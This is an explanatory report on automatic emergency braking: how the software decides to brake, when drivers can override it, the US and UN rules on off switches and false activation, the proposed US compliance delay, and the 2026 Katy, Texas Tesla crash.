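# Who decides when a car brakes: drivers, software and the people at risk

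## How a car decides to brake, and how a driver can overrule it

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car or truck's brakes, or adds to the driver's braking, when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. Pedestrian AEB responds to people on foot as well as vehicles. According to *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems* (Taylor, 2024), European Union law has required AEB that responds to vehicles ahead on every new car since 2024, and from 2026 it must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Other software steers and brakes for a whole journey, and some taxis have no driver.

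When software can brake a car, its decisions may conflict with the driver's. Carmakers and legislators have to decide which of the two prevails and who is responsible for the result, and people outside the car are at risk either way. Systems resolve this conflict differently, largely because of what happens in the second or two before an impact.

The earliest step left the decision to brake with the driver, unlike autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which brakes even if the driver doesn't press the pedal. In 1992, research in a Mercedes-Benz driving simulator in Berlin showed that more than 90 per cent of drivers failed to brake hard enough in an emergency. Brake assist, which Mercedes-Benz introduced in December 1996, makes up the shortfall. It measures how fast and how hard the driver presses the pedal, and applies full braking if the pattern looks like a panic stop. According to IEEE Spectrum's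 *Autonomous Emergency Braking*, the company's 2005 S-Class went a little further. It used radar to look for obstacles, warned the driver and primed the brakes to work better when the driver used them.

### The braking sequence

To brake automatically, a car must first sense what is ahead, usually with a camera, a radar or both. Cameras can fail in low sun, on wet roads or in the dark. A radar's surroundings can also interfere with it. IEEE Spectrum describes a televised demonstration of the 2005 system, held indoors in simulated fog. The radar failed to trigger, and a journalist drove into another Mercedes-Benz. The engineers later blamed the garage's steel interior.

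The software then classifies what the sensors have detected as a car, a cyclist, a person or a piece of street furniture, because an object's class helps to predict how it may move. It uses the class and the object's recent movement to predict a path. This is difficult because the software has to make its prediction before anyone can know whether a pedestrian will stop. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.4 metres a second, so a person 2.5 metres to one side of the car's centreline will be directly in front of it 1.8 seconds later if they keep walking, but in no danger if they stop at the kerb.

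The system then calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the obstacle by the closing speed. This is the number of seconds left before impact if the closing speed stays the same, and the system compares it with thresholds for warning and for braking. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), the international technical rule for AEB in cars and vans, defines time to collision the same way.

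The forward collision warning gives the driver a chance to act before the car brakes, though the time available can be very short. The original text of the United Nations regulation required a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking when the car was closing on another car too fast to avoid it and the software could foresee the collision that early. For a crossing pedestrian, the warning could come at the same moment as the braking.

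Many systems then brake lightly for a moment, which slows the car slightly and gets the driver's attention, before braking fully. *Automatic Emergency Brake System*, a University of the Bundeswehr Munich description of research on how drivers react to these interventions, adds that a system can also brake fully at once when a hazard appears too suddenly for a warning. The UN rule requires emergency braking of at least 5 m/s², a little over half of what a modern car can manage on a good dry road.

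### A pedestrian 25 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of it. Time to collision is 25 divided by 13.9, or 1.8 seconds. If the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², it needs 12.1 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). That leaves 12.9 metres to spend on reacting, which the car uses up in 0.93 seconds. Any response slower than that ends in a collision, at a speed given by

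v² = v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t)

where v₀ is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance and t the time before the brakes bite.

| Who or what brakes | Time before full braking | Distance used up | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idealised software | 0.3 s | 4.2 m | Stops with almost 9 m to spare |
| Slowest response that still avoids a collision | 0.93 s | 12.9 m | Stops just short |
| Typical car in Taylor's tests | 1.17 s | 16.3 m | Hits at about 26 km/h |
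| Driver | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | Hits at about 40 km/h |

The 1.5 seconds for the driver is an assumption, and an attentive person may be faster. The 0.3 seconds for the software is generous. Taylor drove ten cars of model years 2019 to 2022 at 20 and 30 mph towards a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind a fence, and timed how long they took to reach full braking once half the dummy was visible. The median was 1.17 seconds. The cars typically slowed by about 3 km/h in that time, which would reduce the impact speed in the example from 26 to about 19 km/h. The quickest car, a BMW iX, averaged around 0.86 seconds at 30 mph and would have stopped about a metre short. The slowest tenth of the runs took 1.5 seconds or longer, no faster than the assumed driver.

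In 12 of 207 runs, the system did not brake at all. All 12 were in two cars, a Volkswagen Golf and a Land Rover Discovery Sport, and Taylor acknowledges that those particular cars may have had a fault, such as a badly calibrated camera. The tests took place in daylight on dry asphalt, so they provide little evidence of how well the system works in rain or darkness.

The example still shows why the decision shifts towards software as time runs out. If the pedestrian is only 13.9 metres away, one second remains. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to brake hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h without having touched the pedal, while software that responds in 0.3 seconds would cut the impact speed to about 22 km/h. Drivers have the advantage earlier, because someone who sees a child running along the pavement can lift off the accelerator well before there is any collision to calculate. Taylor points out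 that a system may wait until only full braking is enough, after a driver has had the chance to brake gently.

### Why early systems braked late

A reporter for IEEE Spectrum who rode in a test car at the 2013 Frankfurt Motor Show was struck by how late it braked. One of the engineers' reasons for the delay was that the driver may be about to steer around the obstacle, and braking hard at that moment would interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked.

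Seiniger (2021), in *Emergency Brake Assistance for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal highway research institute (BASt), puts the last moment to steer clear at about one second before impact for a car and about two for a truck, at almost any speed. On this view, regulators can require automatic braking only after that point. The last moment to brake comes earlier as speed rises. A car that decelerates at 8 m/s² must be braking fully 0.87 seconds before impact to stop in time from 50 km/h, and 1.74 seconds before impact from 100 km/h. For a car, the two deadlines coincide at about 58 km/h. Below that speed, a system with instant brakes could wait until it was too late to steer clear and still stop in time. At 100 km/h, a car whose system waited until one second before impact would hit at about 65 km/h.

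The first version of the United Nations rule similarly required a car to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 40 km/h, but allowed a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit it at up to 35 km/h. Regulators have since amended these figures. Some newer cars can also steer by themselves in an emergency, so swerving in time no longer always depends on the driver.

The other reason is false activation, often called phantom braking, in which the car brakes when there is nothing to hit. Far more people stop at the kerb than step out in front of a car, so a system that brakes on early, doubtful predictions will mostly brake for nothing. The car behind may then run into it. After a few such events, drivers may switch the system off, an outcome the UN rule names as something to avoid. The risk of false activation also partly explains why the legal requirements are narrow. The UN rule for trucks requires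 full performance only when the situation is "unambiguous", with the vehicle ahead clearly separated from other objects and the road straight. Seiniger, in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, says that most of these conditions exist to prevent mistaken braking, and expects regulators to relax them as the technology improves.

Carmakers were also wary of their customers. A product manager at the supplier Valeo told IEEE Spectrum that manufacturers wanted to win drivers' trust step by step. The German motoring club ADAC marked down a BMW that braked only partially after its warning. The trade-off remains. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention in its entry for *UN Regulation No. 152*.

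### Who has the last word

Four arrangements are in use, and they differ in what happens when the driver and the software want different things.

The mildest systems only warn the driver. Forward collision warning on its own sounds an alarm, but the car does not brake if the driver ignores it.

In the usual form of automatic emergency braking (AEB), the software acts and the driver can override it by steering or using a pedal, which cancels what the system is doing at that moment. Deactivation, which means switching the system off in advance, has separate American and UN rules. The current UN text, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces in draft, lets the driver take control "at any time through a conscious action" such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. Transport Canada tells motorists that turning the steering wheel can be enough.

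A car has to infer a driver's intention from movements, which can be misleading. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich describes a driver whose foot is still on the accelerator when the automatic braking starts. The deceleration throws the driver forward, and the foot pushes the pedal further down. A system that treats a floored accelerator as an override could mistake this for a decision to drive on. Steering raises a similar problem. *Notbremsassistenten in Güterkraftfahrzeugen und Omnibussen* (2021), a position paper on trucks and buses from the German Road Safety Council (DVR), would let a genuine evasive swerve stop the braking, but would let a slight steering movement or use of the indicator do so only at low speeds in towns, if at all.

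Under the third arrangement, the software brakes and can prevent the driver from overruling it. In the systems that the Munich researchers describe, the accelerator stops working during emergency braking, and to drive on afterwards the driver has to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back again. This protects a pedestrian when the driver presses the accelerator by mistake. But when the software is wrong, a driver who has seen that the road is clear cannot use the accelerator to keep the car moving.

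In the fourth, there is no driver, so nobody in the car can override anything. Any human judgement has to come either from the engineers beforehand or from someone at a distance.

### Automation levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The simplest way to tell the levels apart is by who must watch the road.

| Level | What the software does | Who must watch the road |
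| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as AEB does | The driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver |
| 2, driver assistance | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The driver, throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives under set conditions | The software, until it asks the human to take over |
| 4, driverless operation | Drives within a defined area or set of conditions | The software, with no human needed |
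| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | The software |

The most important distinction for a driver is between Levels 2 and 3, and it can be hard to see from the driver's seat. A Level 2 car may let people take their hands off the wheel for long stretches while they are still legally driving. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people mistake such cars for self-driving ones. Some then trust the system too much and stop paying attention, while others distrust it and switch it off.

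At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to stay available. Prime Mover Magazine's *UN adopts first binding regulation for Level 3 autonomous trucks* reports that during automated lane keeping on motorways, the system has primary control, and the driver must be able to answer a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. At Level 4, the driver no longer has to be available to take over.

The automation levels measure how much of the driving the software does, not how easily the driver can overrule it. A driver has less power to override a Level 0 car that disables the accelerator during emergency braking than many Level 2 cars, which return control when the driver touches the brake.

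### The driver in law

Traffic law developed on the assumption that every vehicle has a human driver in control. The classic statement of this assumption is the Convention on Road Traffic, which a United Nations conference in Vienna opened for signature in November 1968 and which has been in force since 1977. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Road Traffic* lists 91 parties, including most European states but not the United States, Japan or China.

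Article 8 of the treaty requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Article 13, in the Dutch government's consolidated text (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, 1968), requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. That duty applies before any emergency starts. In the example above, a driver travelling at 30 km/h with the same 1.5-second reaction time would stop with about 8 metres to spare, nearly as good a result as the idealised software achieves at 50 km/h.

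If driver-assistance software can brake against the driver's wishes, it is doubtful whether the driver is "at all times" able to control the car, as the Vienna Convention requires. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records a proposal from OICA, the carmakers' international association, to resolve this doubt with new wording on automated systems.

In an amendment that took effect in 2016, the parties added paragraph 5bis to Article 8. Under it, a system that influences driving satisfies the treaty if it complies with the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that complies with the regulations passes even if the driver cannot override it, so the amendment does not guarantee that the driver can always overrule the machine, although people often summarise it that way. How far the driver can overrule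 a compliant system depends on the technical regulation for that system.

The treaty still required a vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, which came into force on 14 July 2022 according to Overheid.nl's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, uses a legal fiction to meet that requirement. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), a vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that meets domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how such vehicles may operate. The treaty defines an automated driving system as one that controls the vehicle "on a sustained basis". AEB acts for a second or two, so it falls outside this definition, and a car with nothing more than AEB still needs a human driver.

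Article 34 bis has effect only in the country whose rules apply, so a car that lawfully drives itself in one state may need a human driver in the next. Common technical rules would reduce such differences. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global ones for fully automated driving, including an approval regulation that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says they will typically apply at Level 4 and above. The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and the forum amended about 90 older regulations at the same time to also cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

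## May drivers switch automatic braking off? The American and United Nations rules

UN Regulation No. 152 lets carmakers give drivers a control that switches off automatic emergency braking. The equivalent American standard bans any control whose sole purpose is to do that. The two rules also differ on whether drivers can override the system once it has started braking.

The American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, issued it in May 2024, after Congress ordered an AEB requirement in the 2021 infrastructure law. It covers cars, and other vehicles weighing up to 4,536 kg (10,000 lb) fully loaded. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent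 or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

Most new American cars already had some form of AEB by then. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit it, and about 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had it. But this voluntary commitment covered only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen in crashes at over 40 km/h. The agency also doubted that the market would deliver good pedestrian AEB, because the person it protects is not the one buying the car. An off switch raises the same concern, because a driver who uses it puts other people at risk.

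### What the American standard requires

The warning and the automatic braking must both work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 145 km/h when a vehicle is ahead, and above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h when a pedestrian is ahead. NHTSA (2024), in its reply that November to carmakers who had petitioned against the rule, gives several reasons for the 10 km/h minimum, including that drivers have more time to brake at lower speeds and that software can struggle in tight spaces such as crowded car parks.

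The standard also sets track tests, in which the car must not touch the vehicle ahead or the pedestrian dummy. The tests with a vehicle ahead go up to 100 km/h, while the first version of the UN rule required cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The agency's 2023 proposal for the standard required the car to avoid the collision unaided at up to 80 km/h, and with some braking by the driver at up to 100 km/h.

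Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to accept light contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency calculated that this would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death among pedestrians each year. Even at less than 5 mph (8 km/h), a pedestrian struck by a car has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury.

The carmakers also wanted to be allowed some failures, for example by passing five runs out of seven. Stopping distances vary with the road surface, the temperature and the state of the tyres and brakes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, put this variation at 2.5 to 3 metres or more on the same track. A car that avoids contact 95 per cent of the time has only a 77 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row (0.95 to the fifth power), so its designers would have to aim for a success rate much closer to 100 per cent.

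The agency refused to allow repeated attempts. An older brake standard allows them because human test drivers cannot always get the best performance from the brakes on the first try. That reason does not apply to the AEB tests, in which the car brakes automatically or a robot presses the pedal.

The agency and the Alliance drew opposite conclusions from the agency's 2023 tests. One car avoided contact in every scenario except three of the five in which the vehicle ahead was braking, and in those three it hit that vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. The car cost less than the average new car, and its makers had not designed it to meet the standard. The Alliance replied that fewer than half of the cars tested had avoided the vehicle ahead in every run at 64 km/h and above. Both statements are correct, but the agency argues that it did not have to show that the whole fleet could already pass, because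 the law lets it require technology that most carmakers have yet to develop.

The Alliance did find one real mistake, in a test where a dummy steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The gap between the parked vehicle and the test car was meant to be one metre, but the tolerances could reduce it to 0.75 metres. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would then have 0.15 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and start braking, instead of 0.35. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers the missing quarter of a metre in 0.18 seconds, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The agency confirmed the problem and changed the test so that the gap cannot fall below one metre.

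### When automatic braking may be off

The ban on off switches is narrower than it first appears, because the standard allows AEB to be off in several situations.

| Situation | What FMVSS No. 127 allows |
| --- | --- |
| Law enforcement | A dedicated off control, in certain cases |
| Towing | A "tow mode" that also turns AEB off |
| Low-range four-wheel drive | A driving mode that also turns AEB off |
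| Another vehicle system that interferes with AEB | AEB may go off when that system is on |
| Malfunction, including a blocked sensor | The system may limit its own performance or shut down, with a warning light |

A driver who learns that tow mode turns AEB off could use that mode without a trailer, unless the carmaker prevents this. But the standard requires AEB to come back on when the driver next starts the car. It exempts only four-wheel-drive modes with a mechanical selector, because the car cannot reset those electrically.

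The malfunction rule lets each carmaker decide what counts as a malfunction and shut AEB down completely if one is detected, provided the warning light comes on. Toyota read the rule this way, and NHTSA confirmed that reading. Toyota also made a safety case for shutting the system down, since a misaligned sensor may cause it to brake for things that are not in the car's path.

### Overriding the brakes in the event

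The American ban on off switches does not obviously apply to a driver who steers or presses a pedal during automatic braking, because neither the steering wheel nor the accelerator is a control "designed for the sole purpose" of deactivating AEB.

The standard requires the system to add force when the driver brakes too gently, so a driver cannot override the system by braking lightly. Some of the track tests check this requirement by having a robot press the brake pedal.

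The agency appears to let carmakers decide whether drivers can override automatic braking with the accelerator or steering wheel. In its reply to the petitions, the agency says the rule does not dictate when the brakes come on, how hard they work or any other aspect of AEB performance, except that the car must not hit the test device. On that account, a carmaker may let a sharp swerve cancel the braking, but does not have to. Under the current UN text, the driver must always be able to override the braking as it happens through a conscious action, and the car may also have a switch to disable the system beforehand. In the United States, the driver has no dedicated switch and can override the braking only as far as the manufacturer allows. A later section discusses the difficult question of how a car should interpret a floored accelerator.

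### The case for an off switch

Volkswagen and the Alliance petitioned the agency to allow a manual control. They listed situations in which automatic braking could be unwelcome or dangerous:

- driving on a racetrack, where AEB could interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre close to other cars;
- off-road driving around obstacles, including in electric and all-wheel-drive vehicles that have no low-range gear;
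- parades, car shows and sports events, where cars move close to people;
- support cars that follow the riders in a cycling race;
- roads where some fixed structure repeatedly sets off the brakes;
- a kayak or ski rack that overhangs the windscreen and confuses the sensors.

NHTSA answered some of these more convincingly than others. Off-road modes can already turn AEB off under the exception for interfering systems, which the agency reads broadly enough to include vehicles without a low-range gear. A racing car that its maker does not intend for public roads falls outside the standard. On the kayak, the agency said a well-designed system would detect the overhang and deactivate itself. That prediction about future engineering doesn't help an owner whose car has a badly designed system.

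The agency did not deal separately with parades or cycling races. Parades are less of a problem because the standard does not require AEB to work at 10 km/h or below. A support car in a cycling race travels much faster than that and stays close to the riders for hours, so it is probably the carmakers' best example of a need for an off switch. But cars are very rarely used this way, and the agency could reasonably decline to put a switch in every vehicle for this one use.

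### How often drivers use the switch

The carmakers' best evidence was European data from Volkswagen on more than 30,000 vehicles that complied with UN Regulation No. 152 and had made over 12 million trips between them. Drivers had switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2 per cent of the vehicles, or about 60. The petitioners concluded that drivers had switched it off on fewer than 0.005 per cent of trips, and that a switch which takes several steps to operate would reduce safety very little.

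The second figure looks too low. It corresponds to 600 trips, which is also 60 vehicles multiplied by ten. If the petitioners calculated it that way, they counted only ten deactivations for each of those 60 vehicles, which all had more than ten. They also left out every vehicle with between one and ten. If all the remaining vehicles had exactly ten, on separate trips, the share would be about 2.5 per cent. The true figure is very likely far lower, and the general conclusion that few drivers often use the switch still holds.

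NHTSA rejected the data for a different reason, saying that roads and driving habits in the United States differ from those in Europe and that the petitioners had not shown that Americans would behave the same way. This caution is fair, but it is not evidence that Americans would use the switch more, and the agency offered no figures on that.

A better objection comes from the carmakers, who argued that the American no-contact tests would force cars to brake earlier and more often than necessary. If that is right, American drivers would have more reason to switch AEB off than the Europeans in Volkswagen's sample, whose cars met a different standard. The European data can show that drivers tolerate AEB as it was tuned for Europe, but not how they would respond to a system that annoys them more.

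Rare use of the off switch also supports either policy. If hardly anyone switches AEB off, allowing it does little harm and banning it inconveniences few people. The better policy depends on who switches it off often and where they drive. Sixty owners who do so only for weekends at a racetrack are no danger to pedestrians, but sixty who do so every morning before driving through a town might be.

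### Why cars brake for nothing

The argument over letting drivers switch AEB off is largely about false activation, because few would want to turn it off if it never braked wrongly. False activation has two rather different causes.

In one, the car misreads its surroundings. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking publication, reports that truck drivers have told American regulators about systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. Equipment mounted on the front of a vehicle and misaligned sensors can also cause unnecessary braking. Better sensors and software should reduce such errors, for instance by checking one sensor against another and reassessing the apparent hazard as the car gets closer.

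In the other case, the system detects a real object but wrongly predicts its movement, which a better camera does not solve. For example, the car ahead slows but is about to turn off, or a pedestrian stops at the kerb. Toyota argued that a system can learn to allow for bends and parked cars but cannot determine what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen made the same point about pedestrians, who may change course to avoid the car.

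Higher test speeds make these predictions harder. At 80 km/h, a car that decelerates at 8 m/s² must be braking fully 1.39 seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary vehicle, which is about 0.4 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. To pass the test, the software therefore has to brake while the driver can still steer clear, and it will sometimes brake for a driver who had the situation under control. An override by steering would let that driver continue the swerve, so it is more valuable under the American standard than under a rule with lower test speeds, but only the UN rule guarantees one.

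### The danger to whoever is behind

A false activation endangers the people in the following vehicle as well as those in the car that brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. By the time the rear car starts braking, the front car is travelling about 43 km/h slower and the gap has shrunk to 11 metres. The cars collide less than a second later, still with that difference in speed.

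To avoid the collision, the driver behind needed a gap of 33 metres. A truck that could brake at only 5 m/s² would have needed 52 metres. But if the front car releases its brakes after only half a second, the gap shrinks by just 5 metres before the driver behind reacts, and there will probably be no collision. NHTSA puts the chance of a minor injury at 21.9 per cent even in an impact where the difference in speed is only 10 mph (16 km/h).

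The Alliance argued that the standard would make such crashes more common, because no human driver can react as quickly as a car ahead that has to respond within 0.35 seconds to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The agency pointed out that this simulation showed what could happen after a false activation, not that the standard would cause more of them. It also said that most new vehicles already have AEB, so the additional harm would be insignificant. That reasoning is incomplete, because older cars without AEB will share the road with the new ones for years.

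Nobody had measured how much more often a compliant car would brake unnecessarily. In its economic analysis, the agency assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars, and acknowledged that the estimated benefits would be smaller without this assumption. It expected the benefits to exceed the costs even so, because it valued them at 17 to 21 times the costs. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in translation, gives the estimates as costs of $354 million a year and net benefits of $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes, so extra false braking would have to do nearly $6 billion of harm to cancel even the lower figure.

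False activations are therefore unlikely to outweigh the benefits overall. A particular system may still be unacceptable, because it injures different people from those it saves.

### Tests, recalls and investigations

FMVSS No. 127 includes two false-activation tests, and the agency accepts that these cannot cover every situation that might cause a car to brake unnecessarily. To deal with the others, it relies on its power to investigate defects and have manufacturers recall vehicles. It has opened several investigations into false activations, and carmakers have themselves recalled cars because unexpected braking could lead to a rear-end collision.

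The Alliance considered this unfair. It compared false activations to the injuries that early airbags caused by inflating with great force. NHTSA had dealt with those injuries by changing the airbag standard, and the Alliance thought it should do the same here instead of blaming manufacturers for a side effect of its own rule. NHTSA replied that the force of early airbags was inherent in what the standard required, whereas no rule requires a car to brake when the road ahead is empty. It thought false activations were more like airbag inflators that rupture and throw out debris, because those ruptures come from engineering failures in designing airbags to meet the standard.

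The agency's comparison is better for a car that brakes at a shadow. The Alliance has a stronger case when the car brakes for a real vehicle that then turns off the road, because a system that must avoid every collision in a high-speed test has to brake before a collision is certain. Some unnecessary braking of this kind may be unavoidable in any car that passes the test.

In May 2023 the agency opened an investigation into false activations in certain Freightliner trucks, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. In some cases the truck stopped completely in a traffic lane, a serious hazard to the traffic behind it. The complaints do not show how often the fault occurs, because the number of trips without it is unknown. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still active.

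Truckers have raised these problems in opposing a separate AEB rule for heavy vehicles. When NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates commercial trucking, proposed that rule, they estimated that it could prevent over 19,000 crashes and save 155 lives a year. Lewie Pugh, executive vice-president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, told a House of Representatives committee in 2024 that technology that works on a car may not work on an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck. A tanker's liquid load shifts during braking, so the driver has to stop a tanker differently from a trailer full of paper towels.

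His point is about how a truck should brake, so it would hold even if the sensors never made a mistake. It is a reason to design and test truck systems with different loads, but it does not show that trucks are safer without AEB. The two agencies planned to publish a revised proposal in July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*. In late November, Land Line still described it as scheduled for 2026.

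### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The agency's November 2024 reply left the standard for cars largely intact. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called it "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive. On 17 January 2025 the Alliance (2025) asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

Three days later the incoming Trump administration froze new regulations. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) then postponed the November amendments, which had been due to take effect on 27 January. The freeze did not change carmakers' compliance deadline. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the Department of Transportation asked the court in February to put the case on hold while the department reviewed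 the standard. The Alliance did not oppose the request, and the court granted it. Reuters described the case as still pending in November 2026.

By September 2025 the agency was planning to give carmakers two more years, as Jalopnik's *Feds Back Off On Pretending To Care About Pedestrian Safety* noted. The formal proposal, issued on 24 November 2026, would move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify vehicles would have until 2032 instead of 2030.

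NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposed rule, open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication. Until the agency adopts a final rule, the deadline remains 2029. The word "Extends" in the headline caused some confusion. FenderBender, a trade publication, reported that the agency "has extended" the deadline, while CollisionWeek correctly reported a proposal.

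Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier the agency had cited more encouraging tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In those tests, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 per cent for 2023 models to 56 per cent for 2024 models. The two findings are compatible, because 70 km/h is well below the standard's top test speed, but the agency had used the earlier one to argue that carmakers could meet the whole standard by 2029.

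It now fears that carmakers will be unable to certify some vehicles and so unable to sell them legally. Carmakers settle designs years before a model goes on sale, so a 2029 deadline affects decisions they are making now.

The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own AEB malfunctions. Carmakers asked for such a procedure in 2024, but the agency declined to put one in the regulation. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. In 2024 it called carmakers' warnings about these problems largely speculative. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants the requirements themselves changed, and Bozzella warned that carmakers might otherwise withdraw some models from sale.

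Safety groups objected on the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group is an alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and police organisations. It pointed out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars had some form of AEB. It also found it strange that the Department of Transportation was speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time. The National Consumers League (2026) also condemned the proposed delay.

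The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts systems that would fail the new tests. If the standard would eventually save 362 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean about 724 more deaths in total, spread over the many years it takes for new cars to replace old ones. The number would be smaller if carmakers improved their systems voluntarily in the meantime, or if the agency is right that some carmakers could not have met the 2029 deadline anyway.

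## When the driver presses the accelerator: the Katy crash and Japan's pedal-error rule

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front wall of a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). It killed Martha Avila, aged 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver, Michael Butler, had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance software, and told police that it was on, according to Fortune (2026). But the car's data also show that the accelerator was fully pressed, which overrode the speed set by the software.

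The American AEB standard appears to let carmakers decide how far the accelerator can override the software. In the Katy crash, it overrode the software completely. Under a UN regulation that Japan proposed, by contrast, software can hold the car back at parking speeds if the driver seems to have pressed the wrong pedal.

### The last minute

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings on 15 July. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) puts the crash at about 8:03 pm, in daylight, on a dry road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. The street, Rose Hollow Lane, ends at a junction where through traffic has to turn right, but security-camera footage shows the car going straight on.

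Covering Katy's *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* summarises the prosecutors' criminal complaint. Butler was delivering food for DoorDash and switched FSD back on after a delivery shortly after 8 pm. As the car approached a stop sign, he allegedly pressed the accelerator, and the car went through the intersection. On Rose Hollow Lane, FSD signalled left and began steering towards his next delivery. The pedal went down further, the steering wheel moved back to straight ahead, and the pedal stayed on the floor for about six seconds. The car reached about 73 mph (117 km/h), hit a kerb and left the ground. At that speed it had about six times the kinetic energy it would have had at the speed limit.

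Butler did not touch the brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interference from the floor mat. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, had already posted the main figures on X three days after the crash. He also said the accelerator was still down after the impact, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

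It is still unclear whether Butler or FSD was steering when the car missed its turn. An investigator wrote in the complaint that when a driver presses the accelerator, the driver controls the speed while FSD continues to steer. If that held throughout, FSD was steering and may have missed the turn because the car was already going too fast. Butler may instead have held the wheel straight, or FSD may have disengaged. Engadget wrote that the acceleration disabled the software, but the NTSB said only that the driver overrode it.

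### Why the driver pressed the pedal

The NTSB has not assigned a cause and said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB blamed the driver and not FSD, which goes beyond what the agency published. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, more carefully states that the preliminary findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash.

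The data show that the accelerator was pressed, but not why. Butler may have meant to accelerate, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal.

Prosecutors allege that he overrode the software intentionally. Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* quotes searches that investigators found on his phone, such as "tesla fsd too timid" and "FSD is not aggressive enough for city driving". The searches suggest that he wanted the car to drive faster, which is consistent with the alleged press of the accelerator at the stop sign. They do not explain why anyone would hold the pedal down for six seconds while heading towards a house.

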